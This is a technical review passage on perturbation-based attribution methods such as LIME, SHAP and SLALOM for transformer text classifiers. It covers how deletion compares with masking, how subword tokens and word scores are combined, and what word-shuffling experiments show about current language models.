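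Leemann and colleagues treat the start token as an ordinary token and argue that positional embeddings matter little in practice. They reason that, to output a sum, the small network after the attention step would have to undo the averaging for every possible text, and there are far more texts than it can store. This argument is much weaker than the proof, because multiplying an average by the length of the text is the same operation for every text, so the network wouldn't have to store each text separately. Only experiments can show whether trained classifiers learn this operation.

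### Experiments with positional embeddings

Leemann and colleagues trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, all with positional embeddings, on artificial texts whose true log odds were a sum of word weights. The vocabulary had ten words, including "perfect" with a weight of 1.5, "bad" with −1 and "the" with 0, and the texts averaged 15 words. They then tested the models on texts that contained only "perfect", where the correct log odds rise by 1.5 with each copy. Simple fully connected networks came close to these values, but the transformers' outputs stayed almost constant, regardless of the number of layers. Kernel SHAP scores for "perfect" were too high in short texts and too low in long ones.

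Such texts were extremely rare in the training data. "Perfect" made up 5% of the words, so a random ten-word text would consist entirely of "perfect" about once in ten trillion texts. The experiment shows how the models extrapolate, which may differ from how they treat ordinary texts.

The same study fitted linear surrogates to the transformers' outputs on random texts. Across the three architectures and four depths, the mean squared error ranged from 0.20 to 0.51. Based on the word weights and frequencies, the true log odds have a variance of about 5.6. If the transformers' outputs vary about as much, a sum of word weights leaves only 4% to 9% of the variation unexplained. A transformer can therefore be close to additive on typical texts even if it is far from additive on unusual ones.

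A four-layer BERT shows the failure in texts of one or two words. It gave log odds of 2.5 to both "perfect" and "perfect perfect", −2.6 to "worst" and −2.5 to "worst worst". An additive model can match all four if "perfect" has a weight of 2.5 in first position and 0 in second, and "worst" has weights of −2.6 and 0.1. The additive model predicts −2.6 for "worst perfect", but BERT's output was 0.0. Averaging the scores of the two single words gives −0.05.

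### SLALOM's two scores per token

Leemann and colleagues propose a surrogate that averages in the same way as attention. SLALOM, short for Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model, gives each token a value *v* and an importance *s* and predicts

$$F(t)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,v(t_i),\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}}.$$

A token's value is the log odds that the token would produce on its own. Its importance determines how much that value counts relative to the values of other tokens. In one movie review, "the" had a positive value but very low importance, so almost any other word could outweigh it.

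Short texts are enough to determine both numbers. Suppose a classifier follows SLALOM exactly and gives "good" a score of 2, "the" a score of 0, and "good the" a score of 1.5. Then "good" has a weight of 3/4, three times that of "the", so its importance is higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. For a vocabulary of *V* tokens, 2*V* − 1 runs of the classifier determine everything except a constant that can be added to all importances. Because this procedure is sensitive to small errors, the software instead fits SLALOM to thousands of texts. The fast version uses random pairs of tokens from the text, and the more accurate version uses copies of the text with up to five tokens deleted.

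SLALOM doesn't model word position, so every occurrence of "good" has the same value and importance, whether it follows "not" or "very". Like bag-of-words removal, it cannot give two occurrences of a word opposite effects, but its prediction does depend on how many occurrences remain. It also doesn't score phrases or sentences. The choice of unit is still unsettled for large language models. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, calls attribution for these models largely an open problem and lists pieces of tokens, tokens, spans and documents as possible units.

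### Repeated words under deletion and masking

When all tokens have equal importance, a text's score is the average of its token values, and a repeated word counts each time it occurs. If "good" has a value of 2 and "the" has a value of 0, the text "good good the" scores (2 + 2 + 0)/3 = 4/3.

Deleting one "good" leaves "good the", which scores 1, so the output falls by 1/3. Deleting both leaves "the", which scores 0, so the output falls by 4/3. The two single effects add up to 2/3, half of the joint effect.

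Now suppose we replace each removed word with a neutral mask that has a value of 0 and the same importance as the words. The text still has three tokens, so masking one "good" lowers the score to 2/3 and masking both lowers it to 0. Each mask lowers the score by 2/3, and the two effects add up to 4/3.

| Removed | Fall in score with deletion | Fall in score with masking |
|---|---|---|
| One "good" | 1/3 | 2/3 |
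| Both occurrences of "good" | 4/3 | 4/3 |
| "the" | −2/3 | 0 |

Deletion also gives "the" a score of −2/3, although its value is 0, because the remaining text "good good" has a higher average. In general, deleting a token with weight *α* lowers the output by

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,(v-F),$$

where *F* is the score of the full text. Masking it with an equally important placeholder lowers the output by *α*(*v* − *v*<sub>mask</sub>). Deletion thus compares a token with the average of the text, whereas masking compares it with the placeholder.

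The difference between masking and deletion grows when a word is repeated. In a text with ten occurrences of "good" and one "the", removing all ten lowers the score by 1.82 with either method. Masking just one lowers it by 0.18, and deleting just one lowers it by 0.02. The ten single deletions add up to a tenth of the joint effect, so leave-one-out deletion by position would make "good" look almost irrelevant. Masking helps with this for a classifier that averages, but not for one that only checks whether "good" is present, which produces near-zero scores for single occurrences with either method.

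Real placeholders may not be neutral. If a mask attracts more or less attention than the word it replaces, the other weights shift and the effects no longer add up exactly. Some models have no suitable placeholder. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) studied language models that return probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text, and deleted words by default because those built on GPT-style decoders were not pretrained with a [MASK] symbol.

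LIME also normally explains probabilities, where effects that add up in log odds don't add up exactly. In the masked example, the probability falls by 0.13, from 0.79 to 0.66, when one "good" is masked, and by another 0.16, to 0.50, when both are masked.

Leemann and colleagues also combine SLALOM's two numbers into one score, *v* × *e<sup>s</sup>*, to rank tokens. This score doesn't compare *v* with the text's own score *F*. In the example, "the" gets 0 although deleting it changes the output more than deleting one "good". The omission matters little when *F* is near zero, but explanations are usually for texts that the classifier places clearly in one class, where *F* is far from zero.

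### LIME's formula for an attention classifier

Lopardo and colleagues derived the values that LIME's scores converge to for a simple attention classifier. The classifier has one attention layer with several heads, positional embeddings and a final linear step. LIME replaces each removed word with the unknown-word token, and the classifier pads every text to a fixed length (256 tokens in the experiments), so the attention average always covers the same number of positions.

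With one head, the formula for word *j* is

$$\beta_j\approx\frac{3}{2}\left(\alpha_j u_j-\alpha_h u_h\right).$$

Here *α<sub>j</sub>* is the word's attention weight in the original text, and *u<sub>j</sub>* is its value after the final linear step. Likewise, *α<sub>h</sub>* and *u<sub>h</sub>* are the same quantities for the placeholder in that position. With several heads, the score is the average over them.

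The score is thus proportional to the difference between the word's contribution and the one the placeholder would make, as in the masking example. A word with a large attention weight can still have a score near zero if the final step cancels its value. Attention weights alone would make that word look important. They are also never negative, so they cannot show which words count against the predicted class.

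The factor of 3/2 appears to be too large. When filler makes up most of the padded text, masking words barely changes the attention weights of the remaining tokens, so the classifier is almost linear in the presence vector. Least squares recovers the coefficients of a linear function exactly, so the factor would be 1. The proof treats every number of removed words as equally likely even given that a particular word has survived, when smaller numbers are then more likely. Given that survival, another word remains with probability 2/3, as in the analysis by Mardaoui and Garreau, instead of 1/2. This changes the factor from 3 × (1 − 1/2) = 3/2 to 3 × (1 − 2/3) = 1. The ranking of the words is the same with either factor.

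The derivation assumes that the text is long but much shorter than the padded length, that no token repeats, and that each word is exactly one token. With a subword vocabulary, LIME may mask several tokens when it removes one word, and the formula doesn't cover that case. Lopardo and colleagues expect the formula to hold for repeated words as long as no word makes up a large share of the text. On test reviews with repeated words, the average distance between the predicted and actual lists of scores was 0.808, which is hard to judge without knowing how large the scores were.

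In a classifier with six layers, the absolute LIME scores for one review had a correlation of 0.67 with the average attention weights in the first layer. This result comes from a single document, so it is weak evidence that the formula extends to deeper models.

The approximately additive formula for an attention classifier is compatible with the non-additivity proof. The proof relies on texts of different lengths, whereas masking and padding keep the length constant in the analysis behind the formula. A classifier can therefore be nearly additive over the masked versions of one text without being additive over all texts.

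### Errors around a single document

The proof rules out exact agreement over all texts up to a certain length. A local surrogate only has to approximate the classifier on altered versions of one document, and the proof gives no lower bound on the error of that approximation.

For an averaging classifier with equal importances, the error can be calculated. Deleting *m* of *n* tokens together changes the output by

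$$\frac{n-1}{n-m}$$

times the sum of their leave-one-out scores. In a text of 100 tokens, this factor is 1.1 for ten deleted tokens and 1.98 for fifty. Additive scores are therefore nearly accurate for small deletions and much less so for the large ones that LIME often makes. A linear surrogate fitted to both kinds of text has to compromise between them.

Leemann and colleagues deleted up to ten random tokens from real reviews and used each explanation to predict the change in output. SLALOM's squared error was up to 70% lower than that of the next best method, and LIME, Kernel SHAP and the other additive methods performed similarly to one another. Part of SLALOM's advantage may come from its samples. Its more accurate version is fitted to texts with at most five deletions, which resemble the test texts, whereas LIME by default removes half of a text's distinct words on average. Fitting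 a linear surrogate to SLALOM's samples would separate the effect of the samples from that of SLALOM's non-additive form.

Additive scores did better at ranking tokens than at predicting the size of a change. One standard test of ranking deletes the highest-scoring tokens first and measures how far the output falls. On this test, SLALOM and SHAP were almost equal for IMDB movie reviews (0.866 and 0.868), and SHAP did better for Yelp reviews (0.854 to 0.801). An analyst who only wants to know which words matter most may therefore lose little by using additive scores.

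Additive scores also fail for reasons other than averaging. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) added terms for groups of words that act together. Over 10,000 randomly masked versions of each text, these surrogates were up to about 20% more faithful than additive ones, as measured by *R*², the share of the variation in the output that a surrogate reproduces. The tests included a DistilBERT sentiment classifier with words as units. Masking keeps the length constant, so shorter texts cannot explain the difference. In "Her acting never fails to impress", additive methods give positive scores to "never" and "fails" separately, although the praise depends on the pair.

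Two occurrences of the same word can also interact. Kang and colleagues examined a reworded trolley problem that GPT-4o mini answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

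More meaningful units don't necessarily make a classifier more linear. *LAMP* (2025) fits linear surrogates to language models using factors from natural-language explanations instead of tokens, and its *R*² values are comparable to LIME's.

The fit can be very poor in current models. Delaunay ran Kernel SHAP on yes-or-no questions about pairs of sentences, deleting whole words. The median *R*² was 0.028 for probabilities and 0.333 for log odds. These figures aren't directly comparable because they concern different outputs. Kernel SHAP gives the most weight to texts that keep nearly all or almost none of their words, so both figures reflect the fit far from the original text as well as close to it.

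Probabilities near 0 or 1 cause part of the difficulty. In Delaunay's example, removing one of two redundant cues lowers the log odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. In tests with planted rules, using log odds made it easier to detect that either of two words was enough for a decision, but harder to detect that both were necessary. On natural text, using log odds did not consistently help.

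## Subword tokens and whole words: scoring the pieces or the word

A transformer often receives one word as several tokens. A perturbation explanation can score each token or the whole word, and this choice can change the word's score even when the classifier and the text stay the same.

### How tokenizers split words

A transformer has a fixed vocabulary, with about 30,000 tokens in BERT and 100,000 in GPT-4. A vocabulary of whole words would have to be far larger, and new texts would still contain words outside it. Single characters would cover every text but make the input much longer, as Altinok notes in *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale* (2026). Subword tokenization is the usual compromise, in which common words have their own token and the tokenizer splits rarer words into pieces.

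Tokenizers choose subword pieces in two main ways. Byte-pair encoding starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges pairs that often occur together. The unigram method starts with a large vocabulary and removes pieces until it reaches a set size. Both rely only on statistics, so Truong, Otmakhova and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting subword tokenization*, do not expect the pieces to match the meaningful parts of words.

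BERT's tokenizer splits "ailments" into "ai", "##lm" and "##ents", where "##" marks a piece that continues a word (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, *More Than Words*, 2021). None of the three pieces relates to illness. The tokenizer also splits "appendicitis" into "app", "end", "icit" and "is", which breaks up "-itis", the suffix for inflammation. *Enhancing Clinical Concept Extraction with Contextual Embeddings* (2019) reports this split and notes that it could still work better for the model than one based on a medical dictionary.

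Heavily split words deserve attention because models tend to make more mistakes on texts that contain them. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) found that language models generally did better when the tokenizer left every word in a text whole. One of its examples is "Ostriches", which is split into four tokens. Rare words are more likely to be split and may also be harder to understand, so the splitting may not cause the errors.

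### What remains after removing one piece

Deleting "##lm" from "ailments" leaves the non-word "aients", and deleting the last two pieces of "appendicitis" leaves "append", an unrelated word. The score for a piece therefore depends on how the classifier responds to the rest of the word, as well as on the information the piece carried.

The classifier may not receive the remaining pieces, because many explanation programs turn the altered tokens back into text, which the classifier's tokenizer then splits again. "Aients" could come back as "a", "##ient" and "##s", although the presence vector marks "ai" and "##ents" as present. The text masker in SHAP returns a string by default. Ghosh (2025), in *Explaining News Bias Detection*, used this masker to explain two classifiers that detect biased sentences, and the prediction function tokenized each altered text again.

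Splitting the same text into different tokens can change a model's output. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) found that language models give a string of characters significantly more probability when it is a single token than when it is split. Most of the models were small and trained on English, and the study measured the probability of text, not of a class, so the size of the effect in classifiers is unknown. An analyst could measure the effect in a classifier by splitting a token further without changing the characters. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) applies this test to language models, at 526 positions in twenty sentences.

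SHAP's masker can return token IDs instead of a string, which preserves the remaining pieces exactly. But the classifier may then receive a sequence that its tokenizer would never produce from real text, such as "ai" followed directly by "##ents". Whether the masker returns a string or token IDs, removing part of a word tends to create out-of-distribution input.

Removing the whole word avoids leaving a fragment, but a word split into three tokens can be replaced with either one placeholder or three. In a classifier that averages over tokens, three neutral masks reduce the influence of the remaining words more than one does. SHAP has a setting that replaces a run of masked tokens with a single mask.

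### Deriving the sum, the average and the direct score

There are three common ways to score a word. Direct scoring removes the whole word as one unit. The other two remove its subword tokens separately, then one adds up their scores and the other averages them.

Suppose a classifier's output rises from 0 to 1 only if a text contains the complete phrase "no ailments". "No" is one token and "ailments" is three, so all four tokens must be present. When tokens are added one at a time to compute Shapley values, only the last of these four changes the output. Each is last in a quarter of the possible orders, so each gets a value of 0.25.

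The scores for the three pieces of "ailments" therefore add up to 0.75 and average 0.25. Direct scoring uses only two units, "no" and "ailments". Each comes last in half of the orders, so "ailments" gets 0.5.

The same reasoning works for any number of pieces. Let a word have *k* pieces, and let an effect of size *E* occur only if all *k* pieces and *m* other units are present. Each of the *k* + *m* units is equally likely to complete the set, so each receives *E*/(*k* + *m*). The three word scores are

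$$\text{sum}=\frac{kE}{k+m},\qquad \text{direct}=\frac{E}{1+m},\qquad \text{average}=\frac{E}{k+m}.$$

With *k* = 3, *m* = 1 and *E* = 1, these are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, as in the example.

The summed score is higher than the direct score whenever the word has more than one piece and the effect also requires something outside the word. The ratio between the two scores grows with the number of other units the effect requires. If it requires nine other units instead of one, the sum is 0.25 and the direct score is 0.10, so splitting the word into three pieces multiplies its score by 2.5.

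The extra credit for a split word comes from the other words. "No" gets 0.5 when "ailments" is one unit but only 0.25 when it is three. If "pain" were a single token and the classifier treated "no pain" the same way, "no" would get 0.5 there. An analyst comparing the two texts might conclude that the classifier relies less on "no" in front of "ailments", when the only difference is how the tokenizer splits the two words.

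### When the three scores agree

The sum equals the direct score if the word's effect doesn't depend on the rest of the text, even if the pieces depend on one another. Suppose "ailments" changes the output by 1 regardless of the other words, but only when all three of its pieces are present. Each piece then gets 1/3, and both the sum and the direct score are 1. The average is too small for a split word, even when the word's effect doesn't depend on the rest of the text, because it divides the total effect by the number of pieces. For a word with a single token, the sum, average and direct score are the same.

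Splitting can also lower the summed score. Suppose the classifier still requires both words but responds to "ailments" when any one of its pieces is present. "No" then completes the pair unless it arrives before every piece, so it gets 0.75 and the pieces share 0.25. The sum is also 0.25 if either complete word is enough for the effect, because the pieces get credit only when all three arrive before "no".

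| When the output changes from 0 to 1 | Sum | Direct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pieces of "ailments" are present | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| "No" and all pieces of "ailments" are present | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| "No" and at least one piece of "ailments" are present | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| "No" or all pieces of "ailments" are present | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.08 |

Real classifiers probably need every piece of some words but not of others. *DePass* (2025), which traces a language model's output back through its layers instead of altering the text, gives an example in which "Catal" scored 6.16 and "onia" only 1.27. The first piece almost identifies "Catalonia", so the second may add little.

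The best rule for combining pieces also depends on the explanation method. With leave-one-out, deleting any piece of "ailments" in the original example removes the whole effect. Each piece therefore scores 1, so the sum is 3, while the average and the direct score are 1. For LIME with a wide bandwidth and a long text, the formula for words that act only together gives each of the four tokens 0.2. The sum is 0.6, the direct score 0.5 and the average 0.2. Averaging matches the direct score for leave-one-out when every piece is essential, but it understates the word's effect under the Shapley value and LIME.

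Owen values, a variant of the Shapley value, avoid the problem by dividing credit among groups of units first and then within each group. SHAP's partition explainer computes them over a hierarchy of tokens. According to SHAP's documentation, a group of correlated features receives the credit it would have had as a single unit. If the pieces of "ailments" form one group and "no" another, each group gets 0.5 and the three pieces get 1/6 each, so their sum equals the word's direct score. This works only if the hierarchy keeps the pieces of a word together, and the scores also depend on how it groups the words.

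### What current tools and studies do

SHAP takes its text units from whichever tokenizer the user supplies. With a transformer's own tokenizer, these are subword tokens. The output of SHAP's tutorial *Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification* shows that SHAP chose the partition explainer for the transformer, and ferret also uses this algorithm by default for its SHAP scores. A comment in the tutorial's code calls the subword scores "word-level importance", while AWS uses "token" in its documentation to mean something like an English word. Readers therefore can't tell from an explanation's label alone which units the program removed.

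Interpreto, the library from Poché and colleagues, scores words by default. Its documentation, FOR-sight-ai's *API*, lists five ways to combine token scores into word scores, including the sum, mean and maximum, but only for gradient-based methods. Those methods score every token and need a rule for combining the scores, while a perturbation method can remove the whole word instead.

Published studies use several rules. Ghosh summed the SHAP values of a word's tokens, on the grounds that Shapley values are additive, meaning that they add up to the change in output. Scores computed directly for whole words are additive too, so this is not a reason to prefer summing. The words with the highest average scores in his study included "antisemitic", "heartlessness" and "flippantly". Tokenizers tend to split long and uncommon words like these, so summing may have raised the rank of some of them.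 Scoring the same words directly would show how much of their rank came from splitting.

*TopEx* (2023) also combines token-level Shapley values into word scores, and adds up the absolute word scores over a dataset. It can divide the result by the number of times a word occurs, which removes the effect of frequency but not the effect of splitting words into tokens. *PromptExp* (2024) sums token scores for words, sentences and larger parts of a prompt.

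Zafar and colleagues averaged the scores of a word's pieces when they highlighted words for human readers, but summed token scores when they computed sentence scores indirectly. The readers saw each text in full, with only its highest-scoring tenth highlighted. If a word has three pieces that score 0.25 each, its score is 0.25 with averaging and 0.75 with summing, so the choice of rule can determine whether readers see the word highlighted.

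Another option is to give a word the highest score among its pieces. *Learning to Explain* (2026) does this when comparing explanations with the words that people marked as important, so that methods that split words differently can be judged on the same units. When the pieces share credit, the maximum still depends on how the word is split. For example, "ailments" would get 0.25 as three tokens and 0.5 as one.

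For "Catalonia", the sum is 7.43, the average 3.72 and the maximum 6.16. The word ranks second in its sentence under all three rules, behind "continent" at 13.06. An analyst can run the same check on any list of scored words. A ranking that is the same under all three rules is unlikely to result from the choice of rule.

### Negative prefixes and suffixes in English

Some pieces have their own meaning. Removing "un" from "unintended" leaves "intended", a word with the opposite meaning. If the tokenizer makes "un" a separate token, the score for "un" can show whether the classifier responds to the negation, which a single score for "unintended" cannot.

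Tokenizers often fail to separate a prefix or suffix from the rest of the word. Truong and colleagues tested eight models' tokenizers on 2,089 English words with a negative prefix or suffix. The best tokenizer kept the prefix or suffix as a separate token in about 75% of the words. BERT splits "anticlinal" into "anti", "clin" and "al", while GPT-2 and GPT-4 split it into "antic", "l" and "inal". The second split has no token for the prefix "anti", so the prefix's effect cannot be scored separately.

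A model can still use the meaning of a word that its tokenizer splits badly. In the study by Truong and colleagues, the smaller models distinguished negated from non-negated words with more than 93% accuracy after training. For the larger models, the study found no significant correlation between correct splitting and accuracy on negated words. A low score for every piece of "anticlinal" would therefore be poor evidence that a classifier does not use the prefix.

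A high score for "un" does not prove negation either. The tokenizer of T5, another transformer, also splits "un" from the start of words such as "unidirectional", where it does not mean "not". A version of T5 trained to follow instructions classified 95.8% of 330 such words correctly as non-negated, which suggests that it used the whole word.

Analysts have a practical reason to examine affixes when they explain sentiment classifiers. Truong and colleagues found that models were biased toward negative sentiment for words with negative affixes, although words such as "fearless" and "incredible" are usually praise. Scoring the whole word can show that "fearless" pushes a review's prediction toward negative, but not whether "less" is the reason. Deleting "less" doesn't settle the question, because it leaves "fear", which is itself a negative word.

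Replacing the word can be a cleaner test than deleting it. Captum, the library that Miglani and colleagues describe, lets the user specify a substitute for each unit, such as one city for another. An analyst could replace "unintended" with "intended" and record the change in output, however the tokenizer splits either word. This measures the effect of saying "unintended" rather than "intended", whereas deleting the word measures the effect of mentioning intention at all.

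### Suffix chains in Turkish

A single Turkish word can contain what English expresses in a phrase. Altinok's example "evlerimizden" ("from our houses") consists of "ev" (house), "ler" (plural), "imiz" (our) and "den" (from). These parts are morphemes, the smallest units of a language that carry meaning. Removing the word deletes all four, so a word score in Turkish can cover as much content as a phrase score in English.

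Morphemes are sometimes good units for removal. Removing "imiz" from the Turkish word "evlerimizden" ("from our houses") leaves "evlerden" ("from the houses"), which is also correct Turkish. Because the removal doesn't damage the sentence, the score for "imiz" would measure the effect of "our".

Other removals produce misspellings. "Gelmeyecekti" means "was not going to come", and Altinok divides it into "gel", "me", "yecek" and "ti", where "me" is the negation. Deleting "me" leaves "gelyecekti", but the correct positive form is "gelecekti". The "y" only separates two vowels, so an analyst testing the negation has to remove the "y" as well.

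Standard tokenizers don't reliably find these boundaries. According to Altinok, they often break up stems and blur suffixes. But tokenizers that follow morphemes are not necessarily better for the model. In a comparison that Altinok summarizes, Toraman and colleagues trained Turkish models with five kinds of tokenizer and tested them on six tasks. The two standard subword methods did best overall, with the morpheme-based tokenizer slightly behind. An analyst can still use morphemes as units for a model whose tokenizer splits words differently, as long as the program edits the text and then tokenizes it again.

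Small units also make scores harder to estimate. In one of Altinok's examples, a five-word Turkish sentence becomes 12 morpheme-sized tokens, not counting the period, so the number of possible presence vectors rises from 32 to 4,096. *The Query Channel* (2026) uses information theory to argue that splitting a text too finely may make it impossible to recover faithful token scores from masked versions of it.

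### Languages without spaces between words

Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, and Vietnamese puts them between syllables. Byte-pair encoding and the unigram method both rely on spaces to mark word boundaries, so such languages need a separate step to find the words first, as Truong and colleagues note. SentencePiece, a widely used tokenizer program, avoids this step by treating a space like any other character and splitting the whole text.

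This solves the problem for the model but not for the explanation, because the resulting tokens may not be words. LIME's default splitting rule doesn't find the words either. It treats Chinese characters as letters, so a Chinese clause with no internal punctuation becomes a single "word". It also splits the Vietnamese word for "student", "sinh viên", into two units.

To get word scores in these languages, an analyst needs a program that finds word boundaries. The formulas for split words apply here too, and different programs can place the boundaries differently. If one program treats an expression as one word and another treats it as three, the expression's summed score can differ even though the classifier received the same text.

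### Right-to-left scripts

Correct scores can also become unreadable when plotted. Zia and Malik (2026), in *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, examined SHAP and LIME plots in four right-to-left languages: Arabic, Persian, Hebrew and Urdu. The plots showed the letters in reverse order. In Arabic, Persian and Urdu, which use the Arabic script, letters change shape depending on their neighbors, and the plots also broke the connections between them. The attribution scores were unaffected.

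Zia and Malik drew 200 scored words per language as plot labels and read them back with text-recognition software. They measured the character error rate, which is the number of single-character corrections needed to restore the word, divided by its length. The table compares the default plots with a common workaround, which reshapes and reorders the letters before plotting, and with Zia and Malik's own correction, SHAP-RTL. The last column gives the error rate for larger, correctly drawn labels, which indicates how many errors come from the recognition software.

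| Language | Default | Common workaround | SHAP-RTL | Larger, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.820 | 0.011 | 0.013 | 0.021 |
| Persian | 0.838 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.019 |
| Hebrew | 0.842 | 0.131 | 0.136 | 0.236 |
| Urdu | 0.979 | 0.998 | 0.361 | 0.374 |

The workaround fails for Urdu because it substitutes special characters that the Urdu font doesn't contain. The remaining error with SHAP-RTL is about the same as for the larger labels, so most of it probably comes from the recognition software.

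SHAP and LIME both draw these plots with the Python library Matplotlib. Version 3.11.0, released in June 2026, fixed the default display of Arabic and Persian, but it also made the old workaround reverse the text in all four languages. An analyst who updates Matplotlib and keeps the workaround will get unreadable labels and no error message.

These experiments used classifiers based on whole words and word pairs, so they don't show how subword tokens would look in a plot. Splitting words could make Arabic-script labels harder to read, because letters may change shape when a piece is drawn separately from the rest of the word. Merging the pieces before plotting would avoid this.

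## Experiments on word order, position and phrases

In LIME's default setting, every altered text keeps its remaining words in their original order. LIME may delete words from "The script is not good", but it never produces "good is script not the". People often describe this setting as ignoring word order, which is wrong in this respect.

LIME loses the position of each word, because neither the presence vector nor the surrogate records it. Deletion also changes which words are neighbors. Removing the two middle words from "not long but good" leaves "not good", a phrase the writer never used. In a long text, about one LIME sample in 30 removes those two words and keeps the other two.

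All of LIME's samples keep the words in the same order, so its scores can't show whether a classifier uses word order. Suppose one classifier returns 1 if "not" comes before "good", and another returns 1 if the text contains both words in any order. On "The script is not good", both give the same output for every sample, so they get the same explanation. Setting bow=False doesn't help, because it also keeps the order fixed. Testing whether a classifier depends on word order requires reordering the words.

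### Early experiments with shuffled sentences

In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) tested classifiers based on BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of English language tests. For each task, they shuffled the words of one sentence in examples that the classifier had labeled correctly and left the rest of the input unchanged. In a second test, they swapped only two nouns. The table shows how often the classifiers still gave the original label. Random guessing would match it 50% of the time.

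| What the classifier decides | All words shuffled | Two nouns swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) | 50.7% | 71.8% |
| Whether one text follows from another (RTE) | 75.7% | 85.9% |
| Whether two questions are duplicates (QQP) | 83.2% | 86.9% |
| Whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC) | 83.9% | 96.5% |
| Whether a review sentence is positive (SST-2) | 84.0% | 97.8% |
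| Whether a passage answers a question (QNLI) | 89.4% | 94.3% |

The grammar classifiers correctly rejected almost every shuffled sentence. The other classifiers mostly gave the same answers as before shuffling. This is sometimes reasonable, since a person could also guess that a jumbled sentence containing "thrilling" is praise. But one classifier gave a probability of 0.99 that a passage about Phillips managing the Apollo program answered the question "How long did Apollo manage the Phillips missions?"

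Word matching explains part of this behavior. In the question-answering task, Pham and colleagues identified 15 of RoBERTa's 144 attention heads that linked similar words in the question and the passage, regardless of position. Disabling these heads lowered accuracy from 100% to 75.5%, while disabling 15 random ones lowered it only to 97.0%.

The study also compared LIME scores before and after shuffling. The average size of a word's score fell by 0.036 for grammar and by 0.019 for RTE, but changed by only about 0.008 for the other four tasks. Pham and colleagues conclude that a word contributes almost the same amount whatever surrounds it. Their evidence is weaker than it looks because they used only examples that the classifier had labeled correctly in all five random shuffles, which favors examples where order doesn't matter. The average size can also stay the same while some words' scores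 grow and others shrink.

How much a classifier depends on word order also varies with its training. When Pham and colleagues first trained RoBERTa to detect sentences with two swapped words and then trained it on RTE, its accuracy on shuffled RTE examples fell from 80.8% to 64.0%, while its accuracy on normal text rose slightly. An analyst therefore can't tell from the architecture alone whether a particular classifier depends on word order.

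Another experiment removed word order earlier, during pretraining, when a transformer learns from a large body of general text before being trained on a specific task. Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, pretrained RoBERTa on sentences with shuffled words and then trained it for each task on normal text. On average, it scored only 3.3 percentage points below a normally pretrained model. On PAWS, a paraphrase test designed to require word order, it scored 89.7%, compared with 94.5% for the normally pretrained model. A model without positional embeddings scored only 57.2%, so the model pretrained on shuffled text must have been using position.

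Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, found that some of this order information came from the order of the pieces within each word. Whole words had been shuffled before the tokenizer split them, so each word's pieces stayed together in the right order and gave the model many short, correctly ordered sequences to learn from.

They also tested the shuffled models on harder tasks. Shuffled pretraining lowered scores by an average of 1.75 points on two of these tasks, but by an average of 8.1 points on a group that included pronoun puzzles. One puzzle is "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him." Only word order shows who did the explaining. If a classifier has to solve problems like this, a score for "Sid" or "Mark" that ignores the word's position omits most of the information the classifier needs.

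### Shuffling experiments with current language models

Those studies used models that are small by current standards. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, ran similar tests on eight large language models, including Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7. Most of the tests use pairs of sentences, and the model decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Two sets of such pairs are MNLI and the newer ANLI, whose writers composed sentences to fool strong models.

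The study measures how much of a model's advantage over guessing survives an alteration:

$$R=100\cdot\frac{\text{accuracy on altered text}-\text{chance}}{\text{accuracy on original text}-\text{chance}}.$$

When the words were shuffled, the four models with downloadable parameters kept 32% to 52% of their advantage on MNLI and at most 27% on any part of ANLI. On the same scale, the classifiers in the 2020 study kept 51% to 79% of theirs on every task except grammar. The tasks differ, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis shuffled both sentences instead of one, so this comparison doesn't show that newer models are more sensitive to order.

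The gap between the two sets of pairs is more informative, because it occurs within the same models. Removing all nouns produces a similar gap. Every system that answers without reasoning first kept 36% to 72% on MNLI and 14% to 29% on ANLI. Many MNLI pairs contain a cue to the answer, such as "not" or "never" in the second sentence, which tends to signal a contradiction. Shuffling the words or removing the nouns leaves such cues in place.

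To test this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis collected 368 new pairs that no model could have seen in training, some in the style of MNLI and some without the cues that give away the answer in MNLI. With the nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their advantage on the MNLI-style pairs. When only nouns and verbs remained, so that words such as "not" disappeared, the seven models tested kept more of it on the pairs without those cues. Whether a model seems to ignore order thus depends partly on the test sentences. An analyst who uses a shuffling test to justify bag-of-words removal should run the test on texts like the ones to be explained.

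Damaged text also pushed the models toward a single answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 52% of intact MNLI pairs and to 87% of those without nouns. It kept 22% of its advantage by raw accuracy, but 49% after a correction for the favored answer. Sridhar and colleagues describe the same drift in masked inputs. Because of this drift, a perturbation explanation can assign importance to words whose meaning has little to do with the prediction.

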